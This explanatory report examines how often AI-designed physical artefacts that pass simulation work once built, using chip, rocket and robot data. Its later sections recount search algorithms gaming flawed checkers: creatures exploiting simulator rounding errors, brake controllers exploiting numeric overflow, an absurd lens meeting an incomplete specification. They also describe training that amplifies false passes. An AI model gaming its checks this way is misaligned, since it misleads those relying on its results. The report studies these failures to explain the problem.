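# Can AI design real-world artefacts correctly in one attempt, and how does verification limit capability growth?

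## What counts as getting a real-world design right in one attempt?

Engineering design means deciding what a thing must be like to do its job before anyone makes it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of this work, proposing chips, circuit boards, robots, engine parts and drug molecules. Each of these is an *artefact*, a physical thing made to a design. Most of the work happens inside computers, where an AI system proposes designs and a program evaluates them, and only a few designs ever reach a workshop or laboratory. This works for software because the program engineers test is nearly the same as the one they ship, but a physical part can behave differently from its simulation. This report asks how often AI designs that succeed in simulation also work once made, and how much the time and money needed to find out limit what AI can learn. Both questions require clear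 definitions of "right" and "one attempt".

### A bracket, from specification to physical test

*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) follows a bracket from start to finish at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The bracket was needed to hold a light-steering assembly to the back of EXCITE, a telescope that flies under a balloon to study planets around other stars. Its *specification*, the written statement of what an artefact must do and under what conditions, was six lines long. The bracket had to fit four bolts on the assembly and three on the telescope, and stay clear of the assembly and its light paths. With 1.35 kg attached, it had to survive the jolt of the parachute, which was ten times the force of gravity vertically and three times sideways. Its lowest natural frequency of vibration had to be above 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooler would not make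 it shake. The target mass was 0.2 kg.

Two human experts spent two days on the part. Their first version was too heavy. Their fourth met the requirements but would have been hard to mill or 3D print. An engineer then spent half an hour entering the same requirements into commercial design software, which returned finished shapes after about an hour. The software is an optimiser, not a language model. It calculates the stresses in a block of material, removes material where the stress is low, and repeats. According to Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, it completes 30 to 40 iterations in a few hours.

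Up to this point nobody had cut any metal. The evaluation used finite element analysis, a simulation that divides a part into many small elements and calculates how they bend and vibrate. This is a *checker*, meaning anything used to judge a design without building it. Circuit designers use programs that check for wires too close together. Chip designers use test suites that feed inputs to a simulated chip and compare its outputs with the right ones. A mathematical proof or an AI model's assessment can also serve as a checker. *Predictive Prototyping* (Yong and Camburn, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, as a checker. Given sketches of twelve designs and a database of hobbyists' projects, it predicted cost and performance more accurately than 30 industry experts.

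The next step was a *physical test*, which means building all or part of the artefact and measuring what it does. Workshops milled and printed four versions of the bracket. McClelland's team shook three of them and loaded some to failure. The lowest vibration frequency was within 3% of the prediction, but the parts generally failed at loads more than 200% above the calculated ones. The milled part was also stronger than the printed ones, although the simulation had predicted the opposite.

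The *reality gap* is the difference between a checker's prediction and the behaviour of the built artefact. For the bracket, it was small in one quantity and large in another. The error happened to be on the safe side, so the verdict "strong enough" still held, but the part would have broken if the error had been equally large in the other direction.

Engineers call this sort of judging *verification* or *validation*, but they don't all use the words in the same way. Verification is judging whether a design is right, using a checker or a physical test. NASA's systems engineering handbook accepts both methods and describes testing as the one that takes the most resources. In the same handbook, validation is judging whether a product does what the customer wanted in the place where it is used. People who build simulations use the word more narrowly. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation,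 defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. This is the sense that matters for a checker, because it involves comparing the checker's predictions with what happens. McClelland's tests showed that the simulation predicted well how such brackets vibrate, but predicted poorly when they break.

### Three meanings of "one attempt"

The bracket worked the first time it was built, but the software had already gone through dozens of shapes by then. This could count as one attempt if we count builds, or dozens if we count the shapes the software went through.

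In the strictest meaning, *one-output*, a model produces a single design without feedback from any checker and cannot revise it. *FinHardBench* (2026) reports results of this kind for three circuits that carry out calculations for financial trading. With one language-model call per try, 14 of 18 tries at the easiest circuit passed in simulation, compared with 2 of 18 and 1 of 18 for the other two. Such figures measure a model's unaided skill, but they are only indirect evidence about artefacts, because a simulator graded the designs and nobody manufactured a chip.

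In the *one-build* meaning, the model can try any number of times against a checker, and the attempt that counts is the first physical one. Two coding agents (language models that can run tools and read the results) passed all three *FinHardBench* tasks in simulation once they could use the simulator themselves. Each task took them four to nine calls and under three minutes. The agents ran on newer models than the single-call trials did, so their success cannot be attributed to iteration alone.

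Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise the success rate. In tests of analogue circuit design, *AnalogAgent* (2026) reports that one earlier system produced a passing design 50.1% of the time on the first sample and 96.5% of the time within five, about what five independent attempts with even odds would give. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), Yu, Deng and colleagues at NVIDIA let an agent revise chip code until it passed. After the first round, 47.8% of tasks passed, and all of them passed by the end, with one group of problems taking 82 rounds. The final 100% pass rate measures success against checkers, on benchmarks they describe as "controlled proxies" for chip design.

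The *tested-parts* meaning also allows physical tests, but only of parts, and counts the first complete build as the one attempt. NASA's Apollo 4 flight of 1967 is a good example. It was the first launch of a complete Saturn V, the Moon rocket, and it went well. NASA flew all three stages together instead of trying out each stage first, as it had with earlier rockets. But the third stage, according to the history *Chariots for Apollo*, had already flown on a smaller rocket, and months of ground testing came before the launch. Aircraft makers similarly work up a pyramid of tests, from small samples of material to major structures.

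Evidence for one of these meanings is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Scores from single model calls apply to the one-output meaning, while experiments in which people build AI designs that have passed a simulator apply to the one-build meaning. Much of the record of human engineering, especially for rockets and aircraft, applies to the tested-parts meaning, so it is unfair to judge an AI that had only a simulator against a human success rate from that record.

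This report mainly uses the one-build meaning. Denying an AI its simulator would be odd, since no human engineer works without one and each simulated try is quick and cheap. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a cycle of designing and simulating a mechanical part took 29 seconds on average and cost between 2 and 20 US cents in model fees. The tested-parts meaning is too loose, because it allows physical tests that a good enough checker might make unnecessary.

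*First-attempt success* means that the first complete build meets the specification with no redesign. Fixing a workmanship fault, such as tightening a bolt that a technician left loose, does not count as redesign. NASA separates qualification, which tests a design once, from acceptance, which tests every unit for workmanship faults.

### The real pass rate

The central number for the one-build meaning is the *real pass rate*, the share of designs accepted by the checker that work when built:

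real pass rate = P(works | checker passes)

The real pass rate is the share of designs accepted by the checker that work in reality. In pass/fail terms, the reality gap is the share of accepted designs that fail in reality, called *false passes*. Suppose an AI proposes 100 designs, the checker accepts 40, and 26 of those work when built. The real pass rate is 26/40, or 65%, and the reality gap is 14/40, or 35%. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) defines both quantities this way and reports a real pass rate of 66% for robots designed by AI agents, counting a robot as working if it succeeded in one of up to three tries.

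The number doesn't account for good designs that the checker rejected. Nobody built the 60 rejected designs, so nobody knows how many of them were good. If four were, then 30 of the original 100 would have worked, and the checker raised the chance of a successful build from 30% to 65% but rejected four good designs.

Suppose a weaker designer uses the same checker, and only 10 of its 100 proposals are good. If the checker still accepts 26 in 30 good designs and 14 in 70 bad ones, it will pass about 9 good designs and 18 bad ones. The real pass rate falls to about a third, even though the checker hasn't changed. The rate therefore depends on the designer, the checker and the kind of task together, so it is a mistake to quote it as a property of the simulator or the AI alone, or to apply it to harder designs without new tests.

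### Producing a correct design and knowing that it is correct

An AI can get a real-world design right in one attempt, and McClelland's brackets show this without relying on luck. A program that drew shapes at random would also draw a sound bracket eventually, but it couldn't identify which shape to build. Engineering requires that too, and a correct guess comes with no evidence that it is correct. SEBoK's *System Verification*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, defines verification as confirming by objective evidence that a product meets its requirements.

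A small circuit board shows that a design can be correct before anyone knows it is. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Fable 5 a specification for a satellite-navigation antenna with a built-in amplifier. In about two hours, the model chose the board material, ran professional simulators, drew the layout and prepared the factory files. Human engineers reviewed the work and asked for changes. Every specified figure came out within its limit, and the board passed its electrical and manufacturing rule checks. The design may already have been correct in August 2026, but nobody could know because the team had not yet built and measured the board.

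How much confidence such a pass deserves depends partly on what the checker looks for. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many checks test only necessary conditions. Failing one is evidence of a mistake, while passing them all means only that the checks found none of the faults they look for. Confidence also depends on the margin. The amplifier's simulated noise figure, a measure of the noise it adds to the signal, was 0.77 decibels against a limit of 1. That margin of 0.23 is comfortable if the simulator is usually within 0.05 of the measured value, but it gives little assurance if the simulator is often off by 0.5. Only past comparisons with real boards can show how accurate the simulator is, so validating the checker matters even to someone who intends to build just one thing.

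Physical tests also have limits. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that one success with a robot-control program shows only that the program worked once. A machine that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of working on its first trial. Even the 26 successes in 40 reported above leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%.

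Whether a 65% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. If each new design independently has a 65% chance of working, it takes about one and a half builds on average to get one that works. That would be unacceptable for a Moon rocket but is fine for a bracket, which NASA says can go from design to finished prototype in as little as a week. The useful questions about AI design are how often it succeeds at the first build, for which artefacts, and how much confidence is warranted beforehand.

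### How a checker's verdict trains a model

Checkers are also used to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts the same task several times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the name to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In the common version, the checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the training program compares each score with the average of its group. If two of eight designs pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing designs score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The program divides these differences by the spread of the scores, then adjusts the model to make the two passing designs more likely and the six failing ones less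 likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The calculation uses only the checker's scores, not whether the designs would work in the real world. Gupta and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false passes.

Researchers have begun to train models this way to design physical things. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to build vehicles and catapults from standard parts in the computer game Besiege, using scores from the game's physics as the reward. Training improved the best machine the model found within a fixed number of tries. *NeutronGym* (2026) scores designs for neutron instruments by tracing simulated rays through them, so the reward doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

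In a practical guide to such training, *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a program is attractive as a judge because it returns the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost. A physical test has none of these advantages. A modest training run might use 1,000 design tasks with eight attempts at each. Judging those 8,000 attempts one after another would take under three days at 29 seconds each, but more than 150 years at a week per bracket for physical tests.

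## How often do human engineers succeed on the first build?

Physical tests have always been slow and expensive, so human engineers have had good reason to get the first build right, but they often fail. Most new chips need at least one corrected version before they go into production, and about half of new orbital rockets fail on their first flight. A few one-off machines, such as the Mars rover Curiosity, worked the first time they were used in full, but only after years of tests on their parts. An AI system whose new rockets failed on their first flight half the time would therefore do about as well as human engineers.

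### Chips

Chip design comes closer than most engineering to the one-build meaning of "one attempt". A team tests its design mainly in simulation, then sends it to a factory, which makes masks (the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon) and produces the first chips. If these have a fault the team can't accept, it corrects the design and pays for another round, called a *respin*. *First-silicon success* means the first manufactured version goes into production without a respin. Teams normally manufacture only designs that have passed their checks, so the rate of first-silicon success is roughly the real pass rate for human chip designers and their simulators.

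The main figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA, a seller of chip-design software, has run with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* shows that the reported share of chip projects that avoided a respin stayed at 30% to 33% between 2010 and 2020, apart from a dip to 26% in 2018. Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, gave a figure of 24% for the 2022 survey in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026.

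The 5% figure represents only about 16 people. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a summary of the findings, gives a sample of 604, of whom the 320 counted here work on chips with fixed circuits. The other 284 work on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, so fixing a mistake doesn't require new masks. With 16 people out of 320, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 3% to 8%, which is still well below 14.4%.

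The longer trend is harder to read because the survey changed how it found participants. Up to 2022 they came from industry lists, including the members of Siemens EDA's own training site. From 2024 a commercial sample provider recruited them and screened them for relevant experience, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, which warns against treating results from before and after the switch as equivalent. On this account, the 2024 figure (14.4%) and the 2026 figure (5%) are comparable with each other but not strictly with the earlier 30%. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample came from industry lists. If so, the method changed between 2024 and 2026, and those two figures are not strictly comparable either.

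All of these figures are also self-reported. Nobody checks the answers against factory records, and engineers may differ on what counts as a respin. Each participant describes their most important current project, which is probably harder than their average one. The 2026 sample has a large share of processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips.

Chips now contain more processors and software, and have more safety and security requirements, but Foster writes that the study doesn't establish any of these as the cause of the fall in the rate. A year earlier, in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he had attributed part of the 2024 result to carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had started to design their own chips without the experience of established chipmakers. That explanation is plausible, but it can't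 account for the whole fall, since Foster also described established firms as struggling.

Some of the decline may be deliberate. Frank Schirrmeister of the software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, even though a set of masks for the most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars. A company that has budgeted for a second version has less reason to spend another three months perfecting the first. Schirrmeister also read the 2024 survey as linking 70% of respins to changes in the specification. If a customer changes the requirements halfway through, a first chip can fail to reach production even though it does what the team originally set out to build. The survey therefore measures how often companies put the first version into production, which is less often than they could if they had only one attempt.

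Many of these respondents were already using AI tools. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, mostly to find bugs and write tests, though only 9.0% called it broadly integrated into their work. The survey counted older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI. These figures don't show whether AI raised or lowered first-silicon success. But the 2026 rate no longer measures engineers working without AI, so the figure of about 30%, though older, is the cleaner human baseline for AI-designed chips.

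### New rockets

Rocket builders get more practice than chip designers before their first complete attempt, because they can fire engines on a stand and shake or pressurise whole stages. Their record therefore shows how often a first attempt succeeds when the parts have already been tested. It is also easier to check than chip designers' record, since launches are public and failures are hard to hide.

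Several people have compiled records of rockets' first flights. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) counts the first orbital attempt of each rocket family since Sputnik, to test the belief that new rockets usually fail. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) starts in 1980 to leave out the early years, when people were still learning to build space rockets. *Analysis and Data* (2013), from the launch-data firm Seradata, lists first flights from 1990 onwards. The most recent list is in Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, published after a German company's rocket crashed off Norway in March 2025.

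| Compiled by | Rockets counted | First flights | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | rocket families, 1957 to March 2006 | 48 | 25 (52%), plus 2 partial |
| The Space Review | truly new rockets, 1980 to March 2002 | 29 | 15 (52%) |
| Seradata | brand-new rockets, 1990 to October 2013 | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Slingshot | new rockets, 2010 to March 2025 | 40 | 22 (55%) |

The lists overlap and their definitions differ, but all four give a rate near one half. With 40 flights, the latest figure is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 70%. The rate shows little sign of improvement over the decades, even though simulation has improved enormously. In 2013 Seradata thought it saw an improvement, because only 3 of the 10 brand-new rockets since 2000 had failed on their first flight, but results over the next decade didn't support this.

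Rockets in general are far more reliable than new ones. According to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, 321 of the 329 orbital launches in 2025 reached orbit, or 98%. In Slingshot's list, the failure rate drops from 45% on the first flight to 27% on the second and 6% on the third. Part of that drop occurs because some companies gave up or went bankrupt after early failures and never flew a third time, but much of it comes from engineers finding faults in flight and fixing them. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit.

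Experience matters about as much. In The Space Review's count, 33% of rockets from experienced companies failed on their first flight, against 73% of those from newcomers. Cross and Vesely, two NASA risk analysts, found in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018) that rockets from experienced US developers failed on only 15 of 151 first and second flights, or 10%. Their count includes modified rockets, such as an existing model with a new engine or a different set of boosters. The gap between 10% and 33% suggests that making a small change to a working design is much safer than building a new one, though the two counts also cover different countries and years.

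Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method engineers use to check how likely a rocket is to fail, has tended to underestimate this early risk. It combines estimates of how often each part will fail. Cross and Vesely explain that the result usually describes a mature rocket, whose worst faults have already been found in flight. A new rocket still has its design errors, installation mistakes and quality problems, and for an average rocket the chance of failure on the first flight can be ten times the mature figure.

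Success also needs to be defined before the attempt. The Spectrum rocket in Norway flew for about 30 seconds before it fell into the sea and exploded, and the chief executive of its maker, Isar Aerospace, called the launch "a great success". Under the definition of first-attempt success used here, a rocket meant to reach orbit fails if it does not get there.

A successful first flight also doesn't prove that a design is sound. The American rocket Vulcan succeeded on its first flight in January 2024. On a later flight, the nozzle fell off one of its boosters, though the rocket still delivered its payload. In November 2026, a Vulcan failed and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites, apparently because too little fuel was reaching the engines, according to SlashGear's *Amazon Loses 40 Satellites In Botched Vulcan Rocket Launch* (2026). Investigators had not yet established whether the fault lay in the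 design or in that particular rocket.

### Machines that had to work the first time

Most industries avoid depending on the first build. According to *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023), carmakers each make thousands of prototypes a year and drive them until something breaks. A team sending a single spacecraft to another planet can't test this way, but some have succeeded anyway.

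Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012 by a method that nobody had used before. A parachute slowed the spacecraft, then a rocket-powered platform lowered the rover, about 900 kg, to the ground on cables. Engineers could not test the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air far thicker, so they tested its parts separately. They opened the full-size parachute in a wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. Their first choice of heat-shield material failed in ground tests, so they switched to one that had already protected the Stardust probe on its return to Earth. They combined the parts in simulations, and the complete sequence ran for the first time during the landing on Mars.

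The James Webb Space Telescope had a similar history. It launched folded up in December 2021 and took two weeks to open its mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. NASA had identified 344 single points of failure, any one of which could have crippled the mission. On the ground, engineers had unfolded the sunshield, repaired tears left by one of the tests, and kept the mirrors and instruments in a giant cold vacuum chamber for about three months. But they could not unfold the whole observatory in weightlessness before launch. It worked on the first try, though it was many years late and billions of dollars over its early budgets, partly because of the testing.

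Curiosity and Webb are famous partly because they worked, so they don't give a success rate. *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (2021) counts 5 successes among 16 landers and 4 among 6 rovers. Soviet missions account for 25 of the 35 failures of all kinds in its count, most of them from the early decades, so a modern, well-funded mission has better chances than those totals suggest. Curiosity and Webb show that a very complicated machine can work the first time when a team can test nearly everything except the final combination, but they are not evidence that anyone could have done it from simulation alone.

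### A ball, a ramp and a cup

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes a workshop exercise that shows what separates people who succeed on the first try from people who don't. A metal ball rolls down a plastic toy-car track and off the edge of a table, and participants have to say where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They may measure whatever they like and run parts of the system, such as rolling the ball down the track and stopping it at the bottom, but they get only one full run.

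The flight through the air is simple physics. If the ball leaves the track horizontally at speed *v* and falls a height *H*, it lands at a distance of

d = v × √(2H/g)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The height is easy to measure, so everything depends on the speed. In the account of a typical failure, a participant calculates it from the height of the track, on the assumption that the energy the ball loses in height all turns into speed. This gives 3.4 metres per second and a distance of 0.8 metres. The participant then remembers that some of the energy goes into making the ball spin, corrects for it, checks the arithmetic and misses the cup completely. Those equations assume a rigid track, and this one bends. The participant had noticed the bending and decided to ignore it because it was too hard to calculate.

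The distance is proportional to the speed, so a speed that is 10% too high puts the cup 8 cm too far away, about the width of the cup. The successful participant in the account measures the speed instead of calculating it. He films the ball at the bottom of the track, measures how far it moves between frames, and repeats the measurement to see whether it is consistent. He doesn't need to understand the bending, because the measured speed already includes its effect.

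By the organiser's informal estimate, about 5–15% of attempts to get the ball in the cup succeed, and half of those successes are luck. For example, one person left out a factor of two in the simplest calculation, and the wrong answer happened to suit that day's ramp. The main predictor of success was estimating the ball's speed from video. About half of those who did this got the ball in the cup, though only around four tried. One group measured the speed accurately enough but failed after averaging it with their calculated speed, as a compromise between two members. The ball lands in the same place every time, so nearly all failures come from wrong predictions rather than chance.

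These numbers are small and don't come from an experiment. People who think of filming the ball may also be better at such problems in general. A more basic objection came from a reader who complained that rolling the ball down the entire ramp feels like cheating, since it tests the only difficult part of the system, and who reported that Wentworth thought the task would be much harder without it. The objection is fair, and it makes the exercise more useful as a comparison. The ramp test makes this a tested-parts problem. Without it, participants would be in the position of an AI that has only a simulator, because they would have only their equations, which left out the bending.

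### What first-time successes have in common

The successes depended heavily on parts whose behaviour was already known. Cross and Vesely estimated this effect for an imaginary rocket with three main engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. They added up the failure rates of each kind of part on the first two flights of US rockets, allowing for how many of each the rocket had, and got a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight. When they assumed that the boosters, the upper-stage engines and most of the steering had already flown on other rockets, the estimate fell to 9.0%, about a third of which came from the new main engines. The FAA, which regulates US launches, also allows for experience with similar designs in its rules for estimating a new rocket's chance of failure, along with the amount of testing on the integrated system and the team's experience.

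Margins make up for errors in prediction. The NASA brackets were far stronger than they needed to be, so a poor prediction of their breaking load did no harm. A cup twice as wide would have caught many of the balls that missed. Day explains that rockets have very little margin because their engines run at high temperatures and pressures, where even a small failure can be catastrophic. A rocket that loses an engine crashes, whereas an aeroplane can still glide to a landing. This may be why rocket companies with excellent engineers and good simulations still lose so many first flights.

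Testing the parts separately helped in all these successes, but it can't find a fault that appears only when the parts work together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that a finished chip can fail even when each block is correct and the software starts up properly on an emulator (hardware that imitates the chip). Cross and Vesely likewise trace some early rocket failures to faults that survive because engineers can do so little testing of the whole system before launch. The ball and ramp had only one join, at the end of the track, and only the speed there mattered. A rocket or a processor has thousands of joins, and its designers have to work out which ones matter before they can test them.

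## Why do designs that pass every check fail when built?

A design can pass every check and still fail because no checker covers everything that affects the finished artefact. A simulator may contain a wrong number or leave out a physical effect. The specification may omit a requirement, builders may depart slightly from the drawing, and parts that work separately may interfere with each other. Each fault may be unlikely in any one part, but the more parts a machine has, the more likely it is that at least one will have a fault. Automated search adds to the problem because the highest-scoring design often scores better than it should.

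### What checkers get wrong

Every simulator contains numbers that somebody measured or guessed, and a wrong one can make a bad design pass. The first simulator in RoboBuilder, an experiment with AI-designed robots, assumed that the friction pins joining its toy-brick parts could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres, about what a 50-gram weight exerts at the end of a 5 cm arm. Nehme and colleagues measured the pins and found that they resisted only 4.5, equivalent to a 9-gram weight on the same arm. A frame that looks rigid in such a simulator can sag when built. Measuring a pin is easy, but a simulator has many numbers, and it's hard to know in advance which ones matter.

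More accurate numbers don't help when the simulator leaves out an effect. In the same simulator, gears didn't slip, overloaded joints didn't peel apart, and the battery voltage didn't drop when the motors worked hard. An AI agent added these effects only after comparing simulated runs with videos of real ones. Participants in the ball-and-ramp exercise who ignored the track's bending made the same kind of error.

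Even in a simulator with perfect physics, a useless design can pass if the specification is incomplete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes a search for better optical lenses. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many random variants of a design, keeps those that score best, and varies them again. It found a lens system that met every formal requirement and scored twice as well as the best solutions from earlier work, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had specified a maximum thickness because no human designer would have considered a lens that thick.

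A checker also tends to evaluate one ideal copy of a design, while real copies all differ slightly. RoboBuilder's simulator ran each robot from the planned start, from a start shifted by a millimetre and from a start 50 milliseconds late. This allowed for small differences in the start but not in the robot, and some robots failed because people had built them slightly asymmetrical or put the drivetrain together too tightly. A design that works only if the builder is unusually precise is a bad design, and simulating the ideal copy can't reveal this flaw.

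Finally, parts that each pass inspection can still fail when assembled. Suppose five plates have to fit in a slot 50.3 mm wide, and the drawing allows each plate to be between 9.9 and 10.1 mm thick. Five plates of 10.1 mm all pass inspection, but together they measure 50.5 mm and don't fit. Less obviously, two motors that each work well alone may both stall when they run at the same time, because the voltage of their shared battery drops.

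### How small risks add up

If a machine needs all of its *n* parts, and each part works with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that the whole machine works is

P(machine works) = pⁿ

If a machine needs all 100 of its parts to work, and the parts fail independently, then parts that are each 99% reliable make the machine about 37% reliable (0.99¹⁰⁰). Parts that are each 99.9% reliable make it about 90% reliable. For the machine to be 99% reliable, each part can fail only about once in 10,000 times. The same calculation applies to joints, or to the assumptions behind a design if all of them must be true.

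RoboBuilder offers a rough illustration. Its passing designs had a median of 114 pieces, and if we pick one working robot and one failed robot at random, the working one has fewer pieces about two times in three. This isn't clean evidence of compounding, because robots for harder obstacles may have needed more pieces and would have failed more often anyway.

Parts rarely fail independently, however. If a shared cause makes them fail together, a machine that needs every part is more reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose joints fail only because of a bad batch of pins, which one machine in 100 gets and which ruins all its joints. Each joint is still 99% reliable, but now 99 machines in 100 work instead of 37. If failures tend to occur in different machines, fewer machines work than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 100 machines have one bad joint each, always in a different position,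 and none of them works. A machine with 100 joints that are each 99% reliable can therefore have a reliability anywhere between 0 and 99%.

Backups provide less protection when a single cause can stop them all. Two independent pumps that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 times. If contaminated fuel stops them, they may fail together as often as once in 100. A shared cause can also affect several designs. If a simulator overestimates a pin's strength, it does so for every robot that uses the pin, so after one such robot has failed, a second design from the same simulator is more likely to fail too.

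The formula also leaves out faults caused by parts interfering with each other. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of interfering, a machine made of perfect parts would have only a 61% chance of working. Engineers avoid most of this risk by dividing machines into modules and limiting how one module can affect another, but an automated search doesn't do this unless someone makes it.

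### Why searching harder makes scores less trustworthy

The risks so far apply to any design, but AI systems usually try many designs and keep the one with the highest score, which adds a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. In their simplest case, quoted in the online introduction *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

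The disappointment is much larger when a computer searches through thousands of designs. Suppose that each design has a true quality *Q*, and that the checker makes an error *R*, so that the score is

S = Q + R

Suppose *Q* and *R* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The search tries 1,000 designs and picks the one with the highest score.

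The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

How much of this score is real? Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the total, so on average each accounts for half of it. In general, for bell curves centred on zero,

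expected quality = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(R))

which here is S/2. The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

The search was still worthwhile, because a design picked at random has an expected quality of 0. But the overestimate grows with the number of designs searched. The best of 10 scores about 2.2 and has an expected quality of about 1.1, while the best of a million scores about 6.9 and has an expected quality of about 3.4.

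When a checker uses a pass mark, overestimating a design's quality can make it accept a design that doesn't work. Suppose a design works if its true quality is above 0, and the checker accepts any score above 0. Then 75% of accepted designs work. If both thresholds rise to 3, only about 5% do, although the checker is exactly as accurate as before. The checker now accepts only about 1 design in 59, so a demanding specification requires a longer search, and most accepted designs pass because of an error. Testing more random designs against the same thresholds wouldn't lower the share of accepted designs that work, but asking for the lightest design that passes can, because the search then removes the margin that would have covered the checker's errors.

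Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, which make the score less noisy, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The study involved no physical artefacts, but a design agent uses the same selection step with a simulator.

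Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before relying on them. In the example above, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the same design in first place. The adjustment changes the choice only if the checker is less accurate on some designs than on others and those designs are known.

Checkers are often less reliable on unusual designs, which searches tend to favour. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimisers and AI agents designed aircraft wings with the help of two checkers. A neural network estimated a wing's performance in about a second, while a detailed airflow simulation took about 30 processor-hours on average. Before the simulation could start, a program had to divide the air around the wing into small cells. This step succeeded for 999 of 1,000 wings from an existing collection, though Yang and colleagues had chosen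 wings that had already been simulated successfully. It failed for about 41% of the wings that the optimisers and agents submitted, and the neural network often gave high scores to wings of the kind the simulation couldn't handle. The failures don't prove that those wings would fly badly, but they meant that nobody could confirm the scores.

The errors in the example also followed a bell curve, so very large ones almost never happened. Software faults produce errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 designs have the same errors as before, but the other 10 trigger a fault that raises the standard deviation of their errors to 10. The scores of those 10 designs then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 100), or about 10, and the highest averages about 15. The highest score among the other 990 designs is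 only about 4.6, so the winner nearly always comes from the faulty 10. Its expected quality is 15 × 1/101, or about 0.15, which is hardly better than a random pick.

Searching longer may not help either. If the chance of a large error falls off slowly enough, as a power of its size, the winning design's expected quality eventually drops back towards zero as the search grows, because an extremely high score is almost certainly due to a large error. The opposite holds if true quality has the heavier tail, meaning that a few designs are far better than the rest, and a very high score is then probably deserved.

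### Three decades of exploited checkers

Simulator bugs cause this kind of rare, large error, and searches have been finding them since the 1990s. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and rewarded them for swimming fast. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator calculated motion in short steps, and at high speed the rounding errors added up to free energy, which pushed the creatures through the water at impossible speeds. Sims had to fix the simulator before realistic swimmers won.

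In 1997 another researcher, Robert Feldt, evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot and therefore a perfect score. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores well.

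In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) named the wider problem the "reality gap". They evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in a simulator with no random noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. In the noiseless simulator, one controller evolved to circle a room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and hit things.

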